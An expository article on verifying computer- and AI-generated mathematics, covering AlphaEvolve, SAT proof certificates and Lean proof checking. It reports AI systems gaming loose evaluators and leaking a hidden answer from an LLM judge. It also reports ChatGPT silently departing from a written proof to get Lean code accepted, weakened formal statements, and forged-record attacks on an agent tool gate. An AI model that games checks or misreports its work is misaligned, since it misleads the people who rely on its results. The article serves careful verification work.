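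To see why a trial misses an error at most half the time, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d, say in row i and column j. The trial misses the error only if every entry of Dv is zero. Entry i of Dv is d·vⱼ + s, where s depends only on the other entries of v. Once those are chosen, entry i is s if vⱼ = 0 and s + d if vⱼ = 1. These values differ, so at most one is zero. Since vⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, entry i is zero with probability at most one half. The probability that k independent trials all miss the error is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.

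### Schemes for multiplying small matrices

A finite calculation can sometimes prove that an algorithm is correct for every input. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. His seven products are

M₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), M₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁, M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), M₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁), M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, M₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂), M₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂),

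and the four entries of the answer are

c₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, c₁₂ = M₃ + M₅, c₂₁ = M₂ + M₄, c₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆.

For c₁₂, expanding M₃ + M₅ gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as the definition requires. There are 16 ways to multiply an entry of A by an entry of B, so each entry of the answer has 16 coefficients to check. Two must be 1 and the rest must be 0. The four entries give 64 equations, and if all of them hold, the scheme is correct for all matrices.

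The expansion always keeps the a's to the left of the b's, so the scheme still works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as four 2 × 2 blocks, and using Strassen's scheme once on the blocks and again within each block product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported a scheme for complex 4 × 4 matrices that takes 48, the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting in 56 years. Verifying it means checking 4,096 equations, which is trivial for a computer.

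Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its AlphaEvolve system found the scheme by redesigning much of a program for gradient-based optimization. Such a program adjusts decimals in small steps, so its output may satisfy the equations only approximately. To prove the scheme correct, someone has to replace the decimals with exact coefficients. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists a later variant that also takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex coefficients.

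### Searching with an automatic evaluator

In AlphaEvolve, a large language model proposes changes to a program. An *evaluator*, usually written by the user, runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to develop programs that search for an object. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick tests.

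Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano's team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

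One result is a set of 112 points in a 64 × 64 grid, no three of which form an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but had failed to find them in many months. AlphaEvolve found them in a few days, with advice from Georgiev and colleagues about the likely symmetry. A reader can check the set by confirming that, for each point, the squared distances to the other 111 are all different. Squared distances on a grid are whole numbers, so the check needs no rounding.

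Other objects need an extra step to make them exact. The kissing number is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised its lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, but rounding often keeps such a total above zero. Georgiev and colleagues explain that a total below about 10⁻²⁰ is enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists.

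One way to prove this is to replace the spheres' centres with points that have large whole-number coordinates and lie in nearly the same directions. Suppose every two points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin. Then, in the triangle formed by any two points and the origin, the side joining the two points is at least as long as the other sides, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees, which is enough to keep the spheres from overlapping. For 593 points, the checker must test 175,528 pairs, using only whole numbers.

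Georgiev and colleagues didn't take this step for every result. They also looked for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. They accepted sets with an error below 10⁻⁸, which are strong candidates, and left it to future work to prove that exact designs exist nearby.

A similar open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. These bounds can also be proved with an object that can be written down. To show that the Ramsey number R(5, 5) is more than 42, it is enough to colour every line between 42 points red or blue so that no five points have all their connecting lines in one colour. A program can easily check all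 850,668 groups of five, but the number of groups grows very quickly for larger Ramsey numbers. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of search, with problems that are hard to solve and deterministic programs that check the answers.

### When the evaluator is loose

A search that tries millions of candidates will also find mistakes in the evaluator. In their first experiment, Georgiev and colleagues wanted a function f for which the integral of f(x)f(x + t) stays large for every t from 0 to 1, relative to the size of f. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because of flaws in the estimation method.

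They say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, as they did in related problems. This makes an exact check possible. With steps of width 0.01, for example, the integral changes linearly with t between consecutive multiples of 0.01, so its lowest value must occur at one of 101 values of t. At each of these, the integral is a finite sum of products of step heights, which a computer can calculate exactly if the heights are fractions.

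In another case, the arithmetic was correct but the scoring rule was wrong. The problem was to find the smallest possible proportion of triangles in a large graph with a given proportion of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, each giving a point on a chart of triangles against edges. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under these lines. AlphaEvolve then got an area smaller than the true minimum.

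However, the true curve bulges above some of these lines. A graph with half of all possible edges can be triangle-free, and with two thirds, the minimum proportion of triangles is 2/9. Halfway between, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve could cut off these bulges by choosing its points well.

Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by using the facts that the true curve never falls as the proportion of edges grows and that its slope is never more than 3. Each point therefore gives an upper limit on the curve, which is a horizontal line to the point's left and a line of slope 3 to its right. The evaluator now measured the area below all of these lines, which can't be smaller than the area below the true curve. With this score, the search converged to the correct answer.

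For problems about the signs of polynomials, they compared a fast evaluator using rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions. For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can move around corners in a corridor, they divided the shape into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. This proved a volume of at least 1.81, while their estimate was 1.84.

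Requiring exact answers can also restrict the search. Rounded decimals can't settle whether a point lies exactly on a line, so the search for one problem used only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. This excludes some arrangements that are possible in the plane.

Using a language model as part of the evaluator caused a different problem. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The best programs worded their questions so that the model's answers revealed the formula. Training a model with an evaluator this easy to exploit would be just as risky.

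Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. The mathematical problems probably took less time because most already had a precise definition. People could still make mistakes when turning a definition into a score.

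### Formulas that cover infinitely many cases

Sometimes the object is a formula or program that should work for every size. A checker can test it on particular sizes but can't try them all.

One example is a finite field Kakeya set, a set of points that contains a line in every direction, where the coordinates are remainders on division by a prime p. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 possible points, and counting them directly gives the same number. To check the construction for every such prime, Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, Deep Think, to write a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, to translate it into a form that the proof assistant Lean could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked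 it by hand.

Good results on the tested sizes may not carry over to others. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the evaluator tested programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal on all of those grids, but one that was also tested on other sizes gave inconsistent results.

### Why a Gröbner basis is hard to check

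A Gröbner basis is a simplified form of a system of polynomial equations, with the same solutions. Take the system

x + y − 3 = 0 and xy − 2 = 0.

Multiplying the first polynomial by y and subtracting the second gives y² − 3y + 2, which does not contain x. The Gröbner basis is x + y − 3 and y² − 3y + 2. Solving y² − 3y + 2 = 0 gives y = 1 or y = 2, and x + y − 3 = 0 then gives x.

In general, let F be the original polynomials. The *ideal* of F is the set of all polynomials made by multiplying members of F by any polynomials and adding the results. Once an order for the terms is fixed, each non-zero polynomial has a *leading term*. A set G from the ideal is a Gröbner basis if the leading term of every non-zero polynomial in the ideal is divisible by the leading term of some member of G. To accept G as a Gröbner basis for F, a checker must confirm three conditions.

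The first is that every polynomial in F leaves a remainder of zero on division by G. Checking this takes one division per polynomial and usually requires little computation.

The second is that G is a Gröbner basis of its own ideal. For each pair in G, the checker multiplies both polynomials so that their leading terms match, subtracts, and divides the result, called an S-polynomial, by G. Every remainder must be zero. In the example, the S-polynomial is y²(x + y − 3) − x(y² − 3y + 2). Replacing x with 3 − y turns it into y³ − 6y² + 11y − 6, which is (y − 3)(y² − 3y + 2), so the remainder is zero. A set of t polynomials has t(t − 1)/2 pairs, so this check is usually manageable too.

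The third condition is that every polynomial in G belongs to the ideal of F. Without it, a wrong answer can pass. In the example, the set {x − 2, y − 1} meets the first two conditions but omits the solution x = 1, y = 2. The set {1} meets them for every system, though it would mean that the system has no solutions.

The third condition is easy to check if the solver also supplies multipliers. In the example they are y and −1, because y(x + y − 3) − (xy − 2) = y² − 3y + 2. But the multipliers can be enormous. Without them, the standard test for whether a polynomial belongs to the ideal of F requires a Gröbner basis for F, which is what the solver was supposed to find. In the worst case, the time needed to compute such a basis grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

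Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, trained transformers to write the basis directly. Like Lample and Charton, they made training problems by starting from the answers. They chose a basis G and multiplied it by a matrix of polynomials A to get the system F = AG. For systems with fractional coefficients, their best networks gave the correct basis for 93.7% of problems with two variables and 86.5% with five. When the coefficients were remainders on division by 31, the figure for five variables was only 28.6%.

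Kera and colleagues could score the answers because they already knew G, and a system has only one Gröbner basis in fully reduced form for a given order of terms. For a new system, there is no known answer to compare with. The networks don't output multipliers, so a user can check the first two conditions with little computation, but not the third. The multipliers are available in the training method, where A has an inverse B. Since G = BF, the entries of B are the multipliers. A network that also output B would produce answers that anyone could check, though they might be much longer.

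Some of the networks output coefficients as decimals, and the scoring accepted these if the mean squared error was below 0.1. That is too loose to guarantee the right solutions. For example, y² − 2y + 1 has a real root at y = 1, but y² − 2y + 1.1 has no real roots. A nearly correct basis can still be useful if its leading terms are right, because they can speed up an exact algorithm.

### Valid, but perhaps not the only one or the best

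Substituting x = 2 and y = 1 into the system above proves that they are a solution, but it doesn't show that x = 1 and y = 2 also work. Similarly, an arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but doesn't rule out a larger number. Georgiev and colleagues list an upper bound of 868, which comes from an argument about all possible arrangements rather than a single one.

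In the Olympiad problem, AlphaEvolve only had to find a tiling with few tiles. Georgiev and colleagues note that the harder part is proving that no tiling uses fewer, which AlphaEvolve could not do.

For a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve found a set of 54,265 integers that raised the best known lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Mathematicians soon raised it to 1.173 with methods closer to the older ones. AlphaEvolve's set still proves the bound of 1.1584, but that bound was not the best possible.

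## Checking claims that nothing exists or nothing is better

Anyone can test an arrangement of 593 spheres, but the claim that 594 will not fit is about every possible arrangement, so there is no single object to test. The same difficulty arises with claims that an equation has no solution, that a list of solutions is complete, or that a number is prime and so has no smaller factor except 1.

*The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) divides a claim of optimality into two parts. The claim that the smallest circuit for a task has m gates means that a circuit with m gates exists and that none with m − 1 gates does. Pandey's example is MixColumns, one step of the encryption standard AES. Since 2001, nine published results have reduced the best known number of gates from 108 to 88, the last with help from OpenAI's models. Each circuit is evidence that its number of gates is enough. But the only known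 lower bound is 32, from a simple count, so nobody knows whether 88 is close to the minimum.

### Short certificates from theorems

Sometimes a theorem reduces all the possibilities to something small enough to check, as Liouville's theorem did for e^(x²). Linear programming, which means maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, has a theorem of this kind. Suppose the task is to make 3x + 2y as large as possible, subject to

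x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3 and x, y ≥ 0.

The point (3, 1) satisfies every constraint and gives 11. Doubling the first inequality gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding x ≤ 3 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no point does better. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2, 0 and 1 for the first three constraints.

Finding the best multipliers is another linear programming problem, called the dual. Let the multipliers be p, q and r, none of them negative. The combined inequality must have at least 3 copies of x and 2 of y, so p + q + r ≥ 3 and p + 3q ≥ 2. Any such multipliers prove that 3x + 2y is at most 4p + 6q + 3r. By the duality theorem, if a maximum exists, some choice of multipliers gives a bound equal to it. If the constraints have no solution, some combination of them gives an impossible inequality such as 0 ≤ −1.

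This guarantee fails when the variables must be whole numbers. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, give an example with five variables, each of which must be 0 or 1:

2x + 2y + 2z + u + v ≥ 5 and 2(1 − x) + 2(1 − y) + 2(1 − z) + u + v ≥ 5.

The values x = y = z = ½ and u = v = 1 satisfy both inequalities, so combining the inequalities can't produce a contradiction without rounding. Since u + v is at most 2, the first inequality gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. So x + y + z is at least 1½ and, being a whole number, at least 2. The second inequality then requires u + v ≥ 3, which is impossible. Rounding steps like this can prove any true bound for such problems, but sometimes a proof needs exponentially many of them.

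Polynomial equations have a similar kind of certificate. The equations xy = 1 and x = 0 have no common solution, because

y·x − (xy − 1) = 1.

At a common solution, x and xy − 1 would both be zero, so the left side would be zero. By Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, every polynomial system with no complex solution has multipliers that combine its polynomials to give 1. A checker needs these multipliers before accepting {1} as a Gröbner basis. Their degree can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

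The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no real solution, but it has the complex solutions i and −i, so it has no certificate of this kind. Certificates for real numbers can also use the fact that a square is never negative. For example, to prove that x⁴ − 4x is never below −3, it is enough to write

x⁴ − 4x + 3 = (x² − 1)² + 2(x − 1)².

The right side can't be negative, and it is zero at x = 1, so the minimum of x⁴ − 4x is exactly −3. The checker only has to expand the brackets to confirm that the two sides are equal.

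Hilbert proved in 1888 that some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. Theodore Motzkin published the first explicit example in the 1960s, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. Multiplying it by x² + y² + 1, which is always positive, gives a sum of squares, which proves that Motzkin's polynomial is never negative. Emil Artin had shown in 1927 that every polynomial that is never negative has such a multiplier, but the multiplier may be very large. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition can also determine whether a polynomial is never negative, but it may take too long to finish.

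A Pratt certificate that 31 is prime consists of the number 3 and the factorisation 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. The checker calculates the remainders of four powers of 3 on division by 31:

| Power | Remainder |
| --- | --- |
| 3³⁰ | 1 |
| 3¹⁵ | 30 |
| 3¹⁰ | 25 |
| 3⁶ | 16 |

The exponents 15, 10 and 6 are 30 divided by each of its prime factors. Because 3³⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31, the first power of 3 to do so must have an exponent that divides 30. Every smaller divisor of 30 divides 15, 10 or 6, so if that exponent were less than 30, then 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ or 3⁶ would also leave 1. None does, so the powers from 3¹ to 3³⁰ leave thirty different remainders. None of these shares a factor greater than 1 with 31, because 3 doesn't. They must be all the numbers from 1 to 30, so no number between 1 and 31 divides 31.

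This argument requires 2, 3 and 5 to be prime. For larger numbers, the prime factors need certificates of their own. A certificate for 193707721, the smaller of Cole's two factors, would start from 193707720 = 2³ × 3³ × 5 × 67 × 2677 and include certificates for 67 and 2677. The whole certificate is still short, but finding it may be hard, because the solver has to factorise the number just below the prime.

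As with Cole's factorisation, multiplying a polynomial's factors confirms the product but doesn't show that each factor is irreducible, meaning that it can't be split further. *A Verified Implementation of the Berlekamp–Zassenhaus Factorization Algorithm*, by Divasón, Joosten and colleagues, describes an earlier program of theirs that checked its factorisations but did not guarantee irreducible factors. Several experiments failed to expose a bug in that program, and the researchers found it only when they tried to prove the algorithm correct.

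A polynomial with leading coefficient 1 is irreducible if there is a prime modulo which it doesn't factor, so that prime can serve as a certificate. But some irreducible polynomials, such as x⁴ − 10x² + 1, factor modulo every prime. Divasón and colleagues instead proved that their algorithm always returns irreducible factors. The resulting program is only 2.5 times slower than Mathematica's.

### Proofs that a logical formula has no solution

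For satisfiability, no known theorem gives a short certificate for every "no". A solver can instead record its reasoning as it searches, and the standard format for this record is called DRAT. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, illustrate it with a formula that has four variables and eight conditions, called clauses. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the clauses are

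a ∨ b ∨ ¬c, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, b ∨ c ∨ ¬d, ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d,
a ∨ c ∨ d, ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d, ¬a ∨ b ∨ d, a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d.

A solution must make every clause true. The proof that the formula has no solution has four lines: add ¬a, delete ¬a ∨ b ∨ d, add b, and add the empty clause. Nothing can make the empty clause true, so a formula that contains it has no solution. For each added clause, the checker must confirm that if the formula had a solution before that addition, it still has one afterward.

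When the checker reaches the line that adds b, the formula already contains ¬a, so a is false. The checker sets b to false too. Then a ∨ b ∨ ¬c forces c to be false, and b ∨ c ∨ ¬d forces d to be false. This makes a ∨ c ∨ d false, so b must be true. Following forced values in this way is called unit propagation, and it involves no guessing. Unit propagation also confirms the last line. With a false and b true, a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d forces d to be false, ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d then forces c to be false, and a ∨ c ∨ d is false again.

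The line that adds ¬a needs a different test, because supposing that a is true doesn't force the value of any other variable. The checker instead shows that any solution with a true would still be a solution if a were changed to false. The change could only break a solution if one of the three clauses containing a had no other true part. For a ∨ b ∨ ¬c, that would mean b is false and c is true. But then, with a true, ¬a ∨ b ∨ d forces d to be true, while ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d forces it to be false. The other two clauses lead to similar contradictions, so adding ¬a is safe.

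Deletions need no test, because removing a condition can't destroy a solution. These rules are enough to check proofs with millions of lines. According to Koops and colleagues, the solver essentially only has to print each clause it learns, which may add less than 10% to its running time.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Heule and colleagues used this method to prove that the positive whole numbers can't be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². They showed that the numbers from 1 to 7824 can be divided this way, but those from 1 to 7825 can't. Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize for settling the question.

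The formula has a variable for each number, which is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of its numbers to be in the first group and the other requiring at least one in the second. For 7824, the certificate is a division into two groups, which a computer can check in a second.

For 7825, Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and ran 800 processor cores for about two days, using roughly 35,000 processor hours. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 processor hours. The proof has to establish that their simplifications of the formula were safe, that each of the million cases is impossible, and that together the cases cover every possibility. Even compressed, it took up 14 terabytes, so they published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases,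 from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours.

Part of the reason 7825 fails is easy to follow. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7824, 5180 and 5865 are in one group and 625 and 7800 are in the other. 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², so 7825 can't join either group. The computation is still needed to show that those four numbers are always split this way.

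*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a checker that its developers had formally proved correct. Solving the problem again took 508 days of processor time, and checking the proof, after it was expanded to 389 terabytes, took 2,608 days. The result still depends on the formula being a correct translation of the question. The program that Heule and colleagues used to write the formula is 19 lines long, so a person can read all of it.

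### Proof logging in current solvers

Proofs are now a normal part of satisfiability solving. The SAT Competition extended its proof requirement to every main-track entrant (*Certified UNSAT*, 2020) and disqualifies any solver that produces a wrong proof (*Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*). Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that checking takes about as long as solving. That competition allowed 5,000 seconds to solve a problem and 45,000 to check the proof, and counted the problem as unsolved if the checker ran out of time.

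Proof checking can reduce a solver's performance more when many processors work together. KIT (2026) reports that its solver Mallob solved more problems than any other system at the 2026 competition, but that a version with real-time proof checking did significantly worse. That version also used a different underlying solver, so the checking may not explain the whole difference.

Optimisation has taken longer to reach this stage. Koops and colleagues developed proof logging for problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, and a formally verified checker can confirm the results within 20 times the solving time. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses the same kind of proof to certify that no better plan exists.

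At the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), the best proof-producing solver gave checked answers to 317 of 585 optimisation problems. The same program without proof logging solved 321, only four more. But the overall winner, which produced no proofs, solved 369. A user who insists on proofs therefore cannot use some of the strongest solvers. The organisers warn that they could not check every claim of optimality and that some results "should be taken with caution".

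Pandey added DRAT proofs to his own search for minimal circuits. He had already claimed that 121 results were optimal, based only on a solver's answers. He certified 111 of them with checked proofs and the other ten with a simple count. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, and checking typically took 1.9 times as long as solving. But these circuits have only six to nine inputs, while MixColumns has 32. The proofs also don't cover the translation of the problem into a formula. Pandey's formula excludes some circuits to speed up the search, and only an argument in prose shows that this can't make the search miss a smaller one.

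Checked proofs let people use a solver that no person has read. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI coding agent write separate solvers for 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 per solver. For each family, they compared the new solver with the best of four past competition winners. On a measure that combines speed with a penalty for unsolved problems, the new solvers scored 12 times better on average without proof checking and five times better with it. On one family, the new solver scored 917 times better without checking but worse with it, because the proofs took so long to check.

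Green and colleagues also ran each solver on the families it was not designed for. In seven combinations of solver and family, the checking software rejected an answer. One rejection was due to a real bug in a solver, which could lose a minus sign when a very long line crossed the end of its reading buffer, turning "not x" into "x". The other six rejections were mistakes, caused by a bug in an unverified program that prepares proofs for the verified checker. A bug in that program can make the checking software reject a correct answer, but the verified checker should still reject a false proof.

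AI agents also rewrite the optimisation problems that solvers work on. *RPX* (2026) can certify that a rewritten version has the claimed relation to the original mathematical model, but not that the original model matches the problem someone described in words.

### Correct answers and complete answers

*Grading the Graders* applies a similar distinction to systems that check the work of language models. A correctness check confirms that every proposed answer meets the condition, while a completeness check confirms that no answer that meets the condition is missing. A set of proposed answers can pass either check and fail the other.

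In one problem, a model had to find every value of a for which a function has a maximum of 3 between 0 and 2. The correct values are 0 and 2, but the model gave only 2. Substituting 2 confirmed that it worked, so the answer passed. The check couldn't reveal the missing 0 because it tested only the values the model had proposed.

The paper ranks checks from L0 to L5. L0 is the model's statement that it has checked its work, and L1 applies rules taken from the problem. L2 compares proposed answers with an independent source of truth, which can establish correctness but not completeness. L3 can establish completeness for one property, such as the full set of solutions to an equation, and L4 can do so for a whole domain. L5 would do so for any property at all, which is impossible. Testing more sample points can't raise a check from L2 to L3, because a missed answer could still lie between the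 points.

The paper checks for missing answers by solving the equation with SymPy and comparing all the solutions it finds with the model's. This catches the missing 0, but the user then has to trust that SymPy's list is complete. For a polynomial equation, a factorisation can remove the need for that trust. Writing x² − 2x as x(x − 2) proves that 0 and 2 are the only solutions of x² − 2x = 0, because a product is zero only if one of its factors is.

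On the paper's 20 problems, the system with checking did worse than the bare model, even though its checker had passed all 42 of its own test cases. A good checker doesn't help if the model gives it the wrong question, and the model sometimes made mistakes when combining parts that had passed. Checking the final answer caught one such mistake, in which the system gave the interval from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. But when the final check relied on sample points, it missed three wrong answers because their gaps or missing values fell outside the sample.

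In the paper, Yajie Yin argues that the main benefit of checking is that it reports errors, but acknowledges not having measured how often the reports were right. The bare model's perfect score also left no room for improvement, so the test doesn't show what checking would do on harder problems.

Security claims often depend on completeness too. The paper describes a gate that lets an AI agent use a tool only if trusted records show that someone authorised it. In tests with intact records, the gate blocked every unauthorised call. With 10% of the confirmation records forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The first result held for the attacks the researchers tried, but it could not show that no other attack would work.

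## Checking a proof written for a proof assistant

A DRAT proof is easy to check because each line follows one of a few fixed rules. Proof assistants check proofs in mathematics generally in the same way. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any new proof can use (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

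In 2026, AI systems began to produce Lean proofs far too long for anyone to read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote a guide to judging them, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. It has four questions. Does the formal statement match the claim? Does the code compile? Does the code prove the formal statement? And does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel, the program that checks each step?

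### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", we can give the function that takes a pair and swaps its members. The kernel checks the function by taking h to be any object of type "A and B". The second member of h is a proof of B and the first is a proof of A, so the swapped pair has type "B and A". If the function returned h without swapping, the result would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject the proof.

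Hardly anyone writes proof objects by hand. People and AI systems write short commands, called tactics, and Lean's other programs turn these into complete proof objects. Any of those programs may have bugs, but the kernel should reject a faulty object. The proof object is a certificate, and the kernel checks it the same way whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model produced it.

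Proofs also start from axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another makes related objects equal when a definition groups them together, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. An author can add more axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that unfinished work compiles. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that "sorry" stands for.

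### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts any meaningful statement, true or false.

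This mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all non-negative a and b. If an AI system writes the conditions as a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, the kernel will still accept a proof because the theorem is true, but the theorem no longer covers a = ½.

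Another trap is that a function in Lean must have a value for every input of the right type. Lean therefore defines both 1/0 and the square root of any negative number as zero. If the condition in the inequality were only a + b ≥ 0, it would include a = 10 and b = −1, for which the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5. This is true because of Lean's definition and isn't a fact about ordinary square roots.

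A reader only has to examine the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that a strange lemma inside the proof, such as log(x/x) = 0 for every x, does not invalidate the theorem. Under Lean's conventions the lemma is true even at x = 0, and if the kernel accepts the whole proof, the final theorem follows.

The definitions can still be long. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter, including those of the "sporadic" groups, take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

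He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing that group, and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning can't rule out a definition that is too broad, since a broader definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. (OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code.) For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the conjecture,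 but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think it did.

Counting proved theorems can also overstate progress. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a collaborative effort to multiply whole numbers faster than the best known algorithms. Of its 289 entries, 88% were labeled "Proved". So were five of the ten main projects, but two of those five covered only special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, a DeepSeek model proved 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none of them made progress toward the target theorem.

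Language models can help compare statements, but they are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. In one test that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash classified as formalised were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol accepted no bad statements, but it recognised only 52.4% of the good ones. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) relies on the paper's author instead. It displays each condition of the Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper, so the author can confirm them one at a time without reading the Lean proof.

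### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Many AI-generated results come with both a proof in ordinary language and a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean version may give no support to the written proof, even when both reach the same conclusion.

Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and the proof compiled. The theorem now had a valid proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

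Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the AI revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the code follows the original argument. If that argument contains an error, the AI can only get its code accepted by departing from the argument.

They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and OpenAI proved that, with a suitable external force, a smooth flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean lemma uses m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different method.

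This is a good reason not to treat the paper as checked line by line. Someone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work can't cite the Lean code for it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians also report that many of the pairs in OpenAI's October release diverge in subtle or significant ways.

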